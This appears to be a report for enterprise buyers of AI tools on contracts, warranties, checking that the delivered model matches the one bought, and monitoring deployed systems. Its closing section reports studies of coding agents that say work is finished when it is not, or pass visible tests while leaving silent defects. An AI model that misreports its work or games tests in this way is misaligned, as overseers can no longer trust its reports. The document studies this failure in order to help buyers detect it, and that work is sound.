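SpaceXSI's terms state that outputs are probabilistic and may be wrong, and that the price reflects how the contract divides the risk. Vendors can also argue that results depend on the buyer's data and staff. For example, a vendor that guaranteed an insurer faster claim settlements would have to pay if settlements stayed slow because the insurer's adjusters kept rereading every file.

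That is a good reason for vendors not to guarantee business results they can't control. Sweeney (2026), a consultant who advises buyers, replies in an opinion piece, *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, that vendors promise such results in their sales pitches and then leave the customer with the training, the redesign of work and the risk. Strauss (2026), in another opinion piece, *Enterprise AI has a trust problem*, calls for contracts that guarantee output rather than best effort.

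A more modest approach is to divide the risk by who controls it. The vendor chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides when to update it, while the insurer controls its own files and staff. The vendor could therefore test the tool on a sample of the insurer's files and guarantee an error rate on files of that kind, without promising savings. Random variation is only a small obstacle to this guarantee because it mostly averages out over a few hundred files.

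The argument about price is stronger. A guarantee costs the vendor money, and an insurer whose adjusters check every summary anyway might sensibly prefer a cheaper tool without one. But if a vendor advertises 98% accuracy and won't guarantee even 95% at any price, the insurer should ask how the vendor arrived at the 98%.

### Terms that make performance enforceable

A promise of "accurate summaries" is too vague to enforce. An insurer buying a summarization tool could instead specify that, in 250 files it draws at random, no more than six summaries may omit an injury. The grading rules would be attached to the contract. The insurer can also use this as an acceptance test, which the tool must pass before the insurer pays the set-up fee. Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as an error, so the contract should also name someone to settle disputes.

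US federal purchasing rules offer a model for private buyers. According to Ho and colleagues, agencies should set performance standards when they buy services and can require a test of an unproven product before committing to the full purchase. Contractors must keep evidence that what they supply meets the contract's quality requirements and provide it when the agency requires it. This puts much of the burden of proof on the vendor, which helps a buyer with few staff.

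A target can be measurable and still be too easy to meet. Ho and colleagues describe how federal agencies whose budgets depended on meeting goals learned to set goals they were sure to meet. In 2023, the Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in 164 days but took 218. It relaxed its 2025 target to 215 days. The agency's plan relies on automation to cut the backlog but gives little detail on how to measure the automated tools' accuracy. In a private company, the manager who chose a tool and the vendor who sold it may both prefer a test that is easy to pass.

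The insurer also needs records to prove a failure. SpaceXSI normally deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, or within about an hour if the customer chooses its strictest privacy setting, but an adjuster might discover months later that a summary omitted an injury. SpaceXSI also requires customers to help reproduce any fault they report, which is difficult when the same file can produce a different summary each time. The insurer should keep its own log of each input and output, and the contract should require the vendor to supply the model version that produced each output.

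A buyer can repeat its test when the vendor replaces the model, provided the vendor gives notice of the change. OpenAI's agreement requires notice only if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, and a small fall in accuracy might not qualify. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate, which leaves little time for testing. A buyer would do better with notice of every model change and the right to stay on the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

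Audit rights often cover less than a buyer might assume. OpenAI gives customers an independent auditor's reports on request, but those reports deal with security. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that predicts which college students may drop out, notes that vendor contracts generally prohibit access to the model itself. The study used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to test six ways of making a model's predictions fairer without changing the model. These adjustments shifted disparities between groups of students but did not consistently reduce them. A buyer without access to the model can measure a problem from its outputs but may be unable to fix it, so the buyer needs a contract that obliges the vendor to act on test results.

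If the vendor doesn't act, the buyer needs to be able to end the contract. Under SpaceXSI's terms, a customer can leave with 30 days' notice but still owes any minimum spending it agreed to, unless it terminates because of the vendor's material breach. The warranty excludes output, so poor accuracy might not count as a breach. An insurer can remove the doubt with a contract term that makes two failed tests in a row a material breach and provides a service credit for the first. Sweeney also recommends agreeing on export formats and a cap on renewal prices before signing, while the buyer can still walk away.

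### Paying for each resolved query

Some vendors of customer-service AI charge for each query the system resolves instead of charging a fixed subscription. In principle, the buyer pays nothing for failures and the vendor earns more by improving the product, but this depends heavily on what counts as resolved.

The easiest definition to automate counts a query as resolved if the customer doesn't write back. That includes queries from customers who gave up, phoned instead or believed a wrong answer. It also rewards the vendor for making human staff harder to reach. A vendor could inflate the count further by shortening the wait for a follow-up from a week to a day, or by billing two questions in one chat as two resolutions. Presto's 95% rate for drive-through orders also depended on a favorable definition, which ignored the vendor's own workers.

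Suppose a vendor bills a company for 6,000 resolved queries at $1 each. The company checks a random sample of 200 and finds that 40 (20%) were not resolved. That suggests 4,800 real resolutions, which cost $1.25 each ($6,000 / 4,800). With a sample of this size, the share of unresolved queries could plausibly be from 15% to 26%, which would put the real price between about $1.18 and $1.35.

The tool may still be well worth its price. If a member of staff costs $5 per query, 4,800 real resolutions save $24,000 for a fee of $6,000, and the company would break even at 1,200 real resolutions. The $1,200 it paid for unresolved queries is therefore a smaller problem than the 1,200 customers who left without a proper answer but were counted as successes on the bill. This calculation assumes that staff would otherwise have handled all 4,800 queries, although some customers might have found the answer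 on a help page.

A better definition would count a query as unresolved if the customer asks for a person or raises the same problem within two weeks by chat, email or phone. The two sides could also agree to adjust each bill based on a random sample of queries. But the company saves a dollar for every failure it reports, so it shouldn't be the only one grading the sample.

This kind of pricing suits claims summaries less well, because no event shows that a summary was correct. The insurer could pay for each claim that settles and stays closed, but this would miss overpayments, since a claimant who received too much is unlikely to reopen the case. Sweeney suggests hybrid contracts, in which a basic fee covers the vendor's costs and the rest of the payment depends on agreed results. Before introducing the tool, the buyer would have to record how long claims take and what they cost, so that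 both sides can tell whether anything improved.

### Performance warranties and insurance

Under a performance warranty, the vendor pays the buyer if measured quality falls below an agreed level. The vendor can insure itself against having to pay, or the buyer can insure its own losses from poor performance. Either way, the insurer needs a payout trigger that both sides can measure.

Suppose a vendor warrants that its tool makes errors on no more than 5% of files. An independent reviewer checks 250 random files each month, and the vendor pays $10,000 for every month with 13 or more errors. A tool with a true error rate of 3% meets the warranty, but sampling chance would still trigger a payment in about 4% of months. Over a year, the vendor would have a 39% chance of paying at least once. A tool with a true error rate of 6% would trigger a payment in about 74% of months.

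The underwriter's expected cost is about $4,800 a year for the tool with a 3% error rate and $89,000 for the one with 6%. The underwriter therefore has to know the error rate quite precisely to set a premium, which requires much the same test on the buyer's files as a careful buyer would run. It also has to know how often the vendor changes the model and whether the buyer's mix of files is likely to shift. If it covers many customers of the same vendor, one bad update could bring claims from all of them at once. A vendor with full cover has less reason to prevent errors, so the underwriter would probably make it bear part of each loss.

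Checking whether a system meets its warranty can cost more than the warranty pays. If an expert charges $50 an hour and needs an hour per file, reviewing 250 files a month costs $12,500, which is more than the $10,000 payment. Reviewing them once a quarter instead would cut the annual cost from $150,000 to $50,000. Spending that much could be worthwhile for a contract worth several million dollars, but hardly for one worth $100,000.

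## Checking that the model delivered is the model that was bought

An acceptance test shows how a system behaved on the days of the test. Afterwards, the model underneath an insurer's summary tool can change while the tool's name, price and screen layout stay the same. A contract may require the vendor to announce changes, but that doesn't help if the vendor hides a change or doesn't know about it. The insurer can test whether the service still behaves like a particular model, or whether its answers are still as good. A service can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

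### How a product changes behind its name

The simplest way for the delivered model to differ from the one bought is a version update. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the same questions about prime numbers in March and June 2023. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when told to. The cheaper GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over the same period.

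A vendor can also cut the cost of running a model without changing its version. It can compress the model through quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision so that they take up less memory. It can route some requests to a cheaper model, shorten the time the model spends reasoning, or edit the model's hidden instructions. A server fault can also degrade outputs without anyone intending a change, and a reseller can charge for an expensive model but run a cheaper one.

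Some of these changes are harmless. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a compressed version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general-knowledge benchmark, against 78.2% for the original. An insurer that pays a fixed price per summary might not care about that difference, but it would care if the model it received had different weaknesses from the one it tested.

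### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many answers at once, because a model's outputs vary too much for comparing single answers to work. Asking a model for its name is also a poor test, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one.

1. The tester picks about 25 prompts and sends each one roughly ten times to the service, with the randomness setting fixed. This gives about 250 answers.
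2. The tester does the same with a trusted reference. For an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, anyone can download the original and run it.
3. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they contain the same piece of text. It does this for pairs within each set and for pairs across the two sets.
4. The program adds the two averages within the sets and subtracts twice the average across them. Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 12. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16. If both sets came from the same model, it should be close to zero.
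5. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the program shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the service probably differs from the reference.

In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It detected every swap between unrelated models.

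Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from Meta's originals. At the 1% false alarm rate they used here, chance would explain less than one of those. All four services from Perplexity failed, while all those from Microsoft's Azure and from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. Collecting the answers cost less than $1 per test.

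A failed test doesn't show that the service is worse. On a set of coding tasks, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. A failed test also doesn't show that the provider lied, though only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would alter a model's outputs. An insurer that gets such a result has good reason to repeat its accuracy test.

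### What identity tests miss

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat this kind of test. When a simulated provider used a compressed model for only one request in five, the test flagged it about as often as an honest provider. On smaller models, the test usually missed compression even when every answer came from the compressed version. Programs trained to tell compressed and original models apart by their writing did no better than guessing.

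A provider could also recognise test prompts taken from a public benchmark, send those to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. Honest providers can fail the test too, because different serving software gives slightly different outputs. With randomness turned off, Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the models, and no service's outputs matched theirs exactly.

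Some services also return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each piece of text. These are much more sensitive to model compression than the text alone, but providers can withhold them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely pieces at each step, and Anthropic returned none.

### Closed models and their resellers

No customer can download GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so the only reference for checking a closed model is the developer's own service. A buyer can use it to check a reseller, but not to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic is running the model it advertises.

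In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 20 resellers of these two models with the official services, using questions that the real models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price behaved differently from the official service, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. One cheap reseller's Opus 5 answered 70% of the questions correctly, against 99% for the official service, and did about as badly when the researchers tested it again 11 to 18 days later.

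On the retest, seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a flag. A single check is therefore weak evidence of what a reseller will deliver next month, although the researchers didn't measure how many flags would change by chance alone.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that the buyer received the right model when the substitute is closely related to it. In simulations, the test flagged the substitution only 4% of the time when a quarter of Astra's answers were replaced with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, and 78% of the time when half were replaced.

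*KBF* (2026) uses a similar method, based on facts near the limit of what a model knows. It flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. With so few control tests, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, enough to account for several of the seven flags.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied three unofficial resellers popular with researchers. Of 24 services, 11 appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. The method had a false alarm rate of only 3% in a controlled trial, so most of these 11 results are unlikely to be false alarms.

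Their most useful result for a buyer is that the identity test matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right model at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions there was about 37%, compared with 84% at Google. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. An insurer that had checked only the model's identity would have accepted a service that got most of the medical exam questions wrong.

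A large insurer probably wouldn't buy from an anonymous reseller, but the small vendor that makes its summary tool might, to save money. The insurer should ask the vendor which companies handle its requests. Resellers like those Wu and colleagues tested can read everything that passes through them. For claim files with medical records, that may be a bigger problem than a weaker model.

### Bills for text the buyer can't see

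Most providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. For identical requests, five of the resellers in the study by Wu and colleagues reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. If a claim file contains 20,000 tokens, an extra 60,000 would quadruple the input charge. The researchers could check account balances at six resellers, one of which had reported extra tokens. All six charged exactly their listed price for the tokens they reported, so a buyer checking the invoice against the price list would have found nothing wrong.

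The buyer can compare input token counts with those from the official service, but counts are harder to check for the reasoning that many models write before they answer. *Token Inflation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models showed users only a short summary of this reasoning but billed them for all of it. It examines three proposed methods of auditing token counts and concludes that none can establish the true number. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested 15 services and found behaviour consistent with padded output in seven. This doesn't prove padding, because some models write long answers without it.

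An insurer can control its costs without settling this. It can track what it pays per finished summary and compare that with other vendors' prices, or pay a fixed price per file so that the vendor pays for any extra tokens.

### Attestation and cryptographic proof

Stronger evidence of which model ran requires the provider's cooperation. One method, hardware attestation, relies on processors with a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operator can't tamper with. The processor computes a short code from the exact software and model it has loaded, so changing a single number in the model would change the code. It then signs the code with a key the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the code with the one published for that model.

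For a closed model, the company could publish the code without revealing the model. A customer could then confirm that today's model is the one the company tested in March. The customer would still have to trust the company's account of that test and the processor's manufacturer.

Attestation takes little computing power. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia processor with and without the sealed area. With 64 simultaneous requests, attestation reduced total output by about 3%, and the first word took 16% longer to appear. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. The 3% figure matters most to busy providers. The main obstacle is that providers have to set up the system and publish codes for their models and software, and they have little reason to do so unless customers ask.

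With a cryptographic proof, the customer does not need to trust the hardware. The provider supplies a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output, and the customer's computer checks it. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. Language models add to the work because they make a new prediction for every token they write. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still described the computational overhead for large models as substantial.

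A signature may be enough to check responses that pass through a chain of resellers. Wu and colleagues describe proposals in which the original provider signs each response together with details such as the model used. A reseller could then pass the response on but could not change it without being detected.

### Faults that users noticed first

The best-documented drops in quality are Anthropic's, which the company has described in unusual detail. Other providers may have had similar problems and disclosed less. The 2025 dates below come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The 2026 dates come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which is about its programming tool.

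| Product | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | A wrong server setting corrupted some outputs | 25 to 28 August 2025 (Opus), to 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | A bug in the serving software disturbed the choice of words | Almost two weeks in August and September 2025 |
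| Claude Code | The default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code | A new hidden instruction limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

By late August 2025, developers were complaining on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder, and some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately limiting quality. The company denied this and blamed the three faults. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The blogger Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that privacy controls also slowed the investigation by restricting engineers' access to users' conversations.

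The routing error was hard to detect because at first it affected only about 0.8% of requests, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). That share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Suppose an insurer's tool makes errors on 3% of correctly routed files and 10% of misrouted ones. Its overall error rate would rise from 3% to 3.06% at first and to 4.1% in the worst hour. A test of 250 files would be unlikely to detect even the larger increase.

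Users also noticed the 2026 problems first. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual complaints. Many of its own staff used a different build of the product from the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. The company had tested the length limit for weeks without seeing a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

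Neither the model nor the service that developers reach through the API had changed in any of the 2026 cases. An identity test through the API would have passed, and attestation of the model would have shown the right code. A customer had to test the finished product to see the difference. One customer, Stella Laurenzo, did something close to that. InfoQ (2026) reports that she analysed 6,852 files of saved Claude Code sessions and found the tool increasingly editing code before researching the problem. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms largely match.

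Providers also redirect requests on purpose. In February 2026, a user of OpenAI's programming tool Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. He switched on its logs and found that the older GPT-5.2 was answering requests he had sent to GPT-5.3-Codex (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). According to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company's cybersecurity checks were rerouting suspicious requests, and it had not yet added notifications for users. API requests that trip the same checks return an error instead. The error is better for an insurer, because its staff can see it and deal with the file themselves.

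In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made it less helpful with requests aimed at developing advanced language models. The safeguard did not notify users, though Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the long technical document that accompanied the model (Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the blogger goncalovelosa. Two days after the release, following heavy criticism, the company promised to make the safeguard visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Flagged requests now go to an older model, and the user sees a notice.

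Few insurers develop language models, so the safeguard would hardly have affected them. But less than two months earlier, Anthropic had written in its account of the Claude Code faults that "we never intentionally degrade our models". A buyer that relied on that statement would not have known about this exception, and a test on insurance files would not have revealed it.

### A weekly run on the same files

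A buyer with no outside reference can compare a service with its own past behavior. Researchers have made this cheap for developers with API access. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of additional training, if the provider returns log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes one that starts with a thorough measurement and then runs inexpensive repeat checks. Such methods can show that something changed, but not whether summaries of claim files got worse.

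The insurer can keep 50 files from its acceptance test, for which experts have already written the answers. Every week, a program runs them through the finished product with the same settings and checks the outputs for the facts in the answer key, such as the date of injury. An expert then checks only the files whose results seem to have got worse. The insurer should also log the response time, the cost and the model name that the service reports. The Codex user found his answer in the reported model name, although a dishonest reseller can fake it.

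The files should stay private, and the program should mix them with ordinary work at different times of day. This makes them harder to recognise and gives the insurer a better chance of catching an intermittent fault. Running the set several times in the first week shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

Using the same files each time makes a large drop easy to see. If nine files get worse and one gets better, chance would produce a result that lopsided only about 1% of the time. At that threshold, a weekly test should give a false alarm no more than about once every two years. A tool whose error rate jumps from 2% to 20% would get about ten more of the 50 files wrong. A rise from 2% to 5% would add only one or two errors, so the insurer still needs to rerun the full set of 250 files occasionally.

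After an alarm, the insurer can repeat the run the next day to rule out a temporary fault, then send the vendor the old and new outputs and ask what changed. The files are the same in every run, so the cause must be the product or its settings, not a change in the claims the insurer receives.

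## Detecting errors and decline after deployment

Running the same test files every week can show that a tool has changed, but not how well it handles new claims. An insurer can learn that only by checking the summaries its staff use. Few new claims come with correct answers to check the summaries against, so every method either takes expert time or relies on indirect signs of trouble.

### What a dashboard leaves out

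Software dashboards typically show uptime, speed, the number of users and perhaps their ratings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "operational monitoring", which checks infrastructure, from "functionality monitoring", which checks whether the system still works as intended.

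Suppose a tool that summarizes insurance claims starts leaving out the second injury whenever a file mentions two. Uptime and speed stay the same, and adjusters may even rate the tool higher because its summaries are shorter. A dashboard that tracks these measures won't reveal the error, so somebody has to compare summaries with their files to find it.

Satisfaction is an equally poor guide to the accuracy of AI scribes. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 studies. Clinicians were consistently satisfied, but few studies formally checked the notes, and those that did found substantial error rates.

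A quality measure on a dashboard helps only if it reflects the errors people face. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for a dashboard that shows figures for different groups of students converging while the errors stay the same or get worse. Similarly, an insurer's average error rate can look fine while the tool fails on most handwritten files, so the insurer should track errors separately for each type of file.

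### Grading a random sample of live work

The most direct check is to have experts grade a random sample of each week's summaries against the source files. This requires the same written grading rules and expert hours as a test before purchase, and it can catch omissions as well as invented details.

Suppose the tool normally makes errors on 2% of files, and the insurer wants to notice if that rises to 4%. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the rise, it needs to grade about

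((1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / 0.02)² ≈ 390 files.

Checking 390 files at 100 a week takes roughly four weeks. The insurer should expect about 8 errors in those files at the old error rate and 16 at the new one, and it could raise the alarm at 13. If it processes 2,000 files a week, it will have accumulated about 160 extra faulty summaries in those four weeks. Larger declines show up much sooner, and about 40 files are enough to detect a jump to a 10% error rate.

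The calculation assumes that the insurer knows the normal error rate precisely. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample, it needs about 900 files from each period. With a 5% risk of a false alarm in every four-week period, the chance of at least one in a year is about 49% (1 − 0.95¹³). The insurer should therefore grade more files after an alarm before it blames the vendor.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes sampling in a two-month pilot of an AI scribe. Physicians checked 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if uncorrected. An insurer would probably care more about harmful errors than about the total, but harmful errors are rarer, so detecting a rise in them takes even more files.

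Experts who grade an AI tool's output can also make mistakes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of the discrepancies between them were human errors. Someone should therefore recheck each error the graders report before counting it against the tool.

### Waiting for outcomes, complaints and corrections

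Buyers can check some outputs without grading them, because the correct answer becomes known later. When a claim closes, an insurer can compare the claim's final cost with the tool's estimate, as long as it kept the estimate and a record of which version produced it. But by the time an injury claim closes, the vendor has probably replaced the model.

Outcomes are also hard to interpret when staff act on the tool's output. McConvey and colleagues describe a hypothetical but typical student whom a model wrongly scores as likely to succeed. His adviser learns that he is struggling only when he fails to register for the next term. The outcome is harder to interpret when the model flags a student as at risk and the student then does well, because the flag may have been wrong or the adviser's help may have worked.

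Complaints arrive sooner, but only about errors that someone notices and minds. Participants in NIST's workshops warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A sudden rise in complaints is still worth investigating, since users noticed faults in Anthropic's systems before the company understood them.

An insurer can also track how often adjusters correct a summary or override a recommendation. This takes little work if the software logs every edit. But *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that few edits can mean either an accurate model or careless reviewers. If adjusters correct 10% of summaries in March and 4% in September, the tool may have improved, or the adjusters may have stopped reading the files. Experts can find out which by grading some of the summaries adjusters left unchanged.

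### Watching for drift in the inputs

Drift occurs when the inputs, the task or the system change over time in a way that alters performance. A program can track the inputs without access to correct answers. For claim files, it might record length, document types and the share that are handwritten.

Suppose the tool makes errors on 2% of typed files and 40% of handwritten ones. After a flood, handwritten files rise from 1% of the total to 10%, which raises the overall error rate from 2.4% to 5.8%. The program could detect the new mix within days.

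The population stability index is a common measure of such a change. For each category, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results. In this case, the index is 0.09 × ln(0.10/0.01) − 0.09 × ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.22. Credit-risk teams often investigate values above 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a major shift.

Those thresholds are only conventions. The index measures how much the mix of files changed, so it would be just as high if the flood had brought in easy files. It would stay at zero if the vendor installed a faulty update or a new law changed which facts a summary must include. Tracking the outputs, such as the share of summaries that list no injury, can expose some of these problems. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners still struggle to set baselines and decide how large a deviation should trigger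 action.

### Planting cases with known answers

An insurer can also mix test files with known answers into the ordinary work. The files have to look real, and somebody has to remove them before the insurer pays out on them. To test its staff, the insurer can plant a faulty summary and see whether the adjuster notices.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used this method to test AI systems that check research papers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper.

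Planted errors give an exact catch rate, but only for errors like the planted ones. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely his resemble the errors in real papers. He also didn't count false positives, so a system that flagged every sentence could have got a perfect score. An insurer should plant correct summaries as well as faulty ones, and some of the faults should be omissions.

A catch rate also depends on how much checking the reviewer can do. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that checked AI-written drafts for a single wrong figure caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Vendors that advertise an automatic checker should therefore say how much checking it does at the advertised price.

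### Correcting the count of an AI judge

Experts can grade only a small share of the files, while an AI judge can compare every summary with its file and flag the ones that seem wrong. But *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the judge's errors generally bias the error rate calculated from its flags.

Suppose a judge flags 8% of summaries. Experts have found that it flags 70% of the wrong ones (its sensitivity) and leaves 97% of the correct ones alone (its specificity). Its flags are a mix of real errors and false alarms:

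share flagged = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the error rate gives the correction:

error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.67 ≈ 7.5%

For 1,000 summaries, the numbers look roughly like this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 52 | 23 | 75 |
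| Correct | 28 | 897 | 925 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The raw 8% is close to the true error rate only because the 28 false alarms roughly offset the 23 missed errors. If the true rate fell to 2%, the judge would still flag 4.3% of summaries.

The correction needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the insurer can learn those only by having people grade some of the same summaries. A rough guess isn't good enough, because a specificity of 95% instead of 97% would change the corrected error rate from 7.5% to 4.6%.

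These human labels cost money. Suppose experts have graded 300 correct and 50 wrong summaries to calibrate the judge, which then checks 5,000 more. The corrected rate is 7.5%, plus or minus about three points by Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula. The insurer could get a slightly narrower range by skipping the judge and having experts grade 350 random files. With these numbers, the judge saves money only if the insurer can keep using the same calibration for months.

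An old calibration may no longer be valid. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of calibrating a judge on one model's answers and reusing the result for another's. He measures a judge's quality by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are uninformative. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The correction divides by this number, so a low value magnifies any mistake in the calibration. In one comparison, reusing a calibration led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

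An insurer would face the same problem if the vendor replaced the model, because the new one might make errors that the judge is more likely to miss. Experts should grade a new batch after any known change. Another method, PPI++, starts from the error rate in the experts' sample and uses the judge only to refine it. It was more reliable in Fiedler's simulations but generally needs new human labels for each model.

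### How often human reviewers catch errors

Many organisations rely on an employee to read each output before anyone acts on it. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that this works only if the reviewer can spot errors and actually does the review. It adds that published studies of scribes measure neither.

Review works best when the reviewer already knows the facts. *For the record*, a survey of research on dictation tools and AI scribes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a record of procedures that nobody had performed. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the error and the least experienced left it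 in.

Experts seem to do worse when they judge unfamiliar material. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately falsified. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught only 55% of the largest errors, which were off by four points. If adjusters did equally well with a tool that is wrong on 5% of files, they would catch 22 of the 50 errors in 1,000 files and question 95 correct summaries.

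Seeing the AI's answer can also change the reviewer's own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathologists, who were reluctant to give up their own first assessments. It found clear cases of wrong advice leading them into error about 7% of the time. The two experiments differ in many ways, but an insurer could try having adjusters note the main injuries in a file before they open the summary. That would use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

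Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to a tool. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period. Yu and colleagues suspect habit, but they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Better code also needs fewer comments, so the drop in comments doesn't show which explanation is right.

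Better tools can make reviewing harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and an analysis in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. An adjuster who finds one error in 500 summaries has less reason to keep looking than an adjuster who finds one in 20.

An employer can look for signs that staff are reviewing AI output less attentively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether people spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. It recommends rotating staff between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. Planting errors in the AI's output, and recording how many the reviewers catch, would test more directly whether these measures help.

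### Agents that report unfinished work as done

An adjuster can compare a summary with the file, but an AI agent may return only a message that it has finished a job. If an agent reports that it has corrected the payments on 50 claims, the insurer should check those payments in the payment system. A program can check every claim, but it will detect only the problems its author thought to test for.

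Coding agents can pass all the visible tests and still leave the job incomplete. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people supervise a coding agent, calls this a silent defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of designing tests that could reveal the specific defect.

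*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines coding agents' security repairs that passed their tests but left the software unsafe. Some agents omitted a necessary protection, some added an inadequate one and some introduced a new weakness. Even when looking for these failures, two reviewers gave the same verdict on only 28 of 35 suspected cases.

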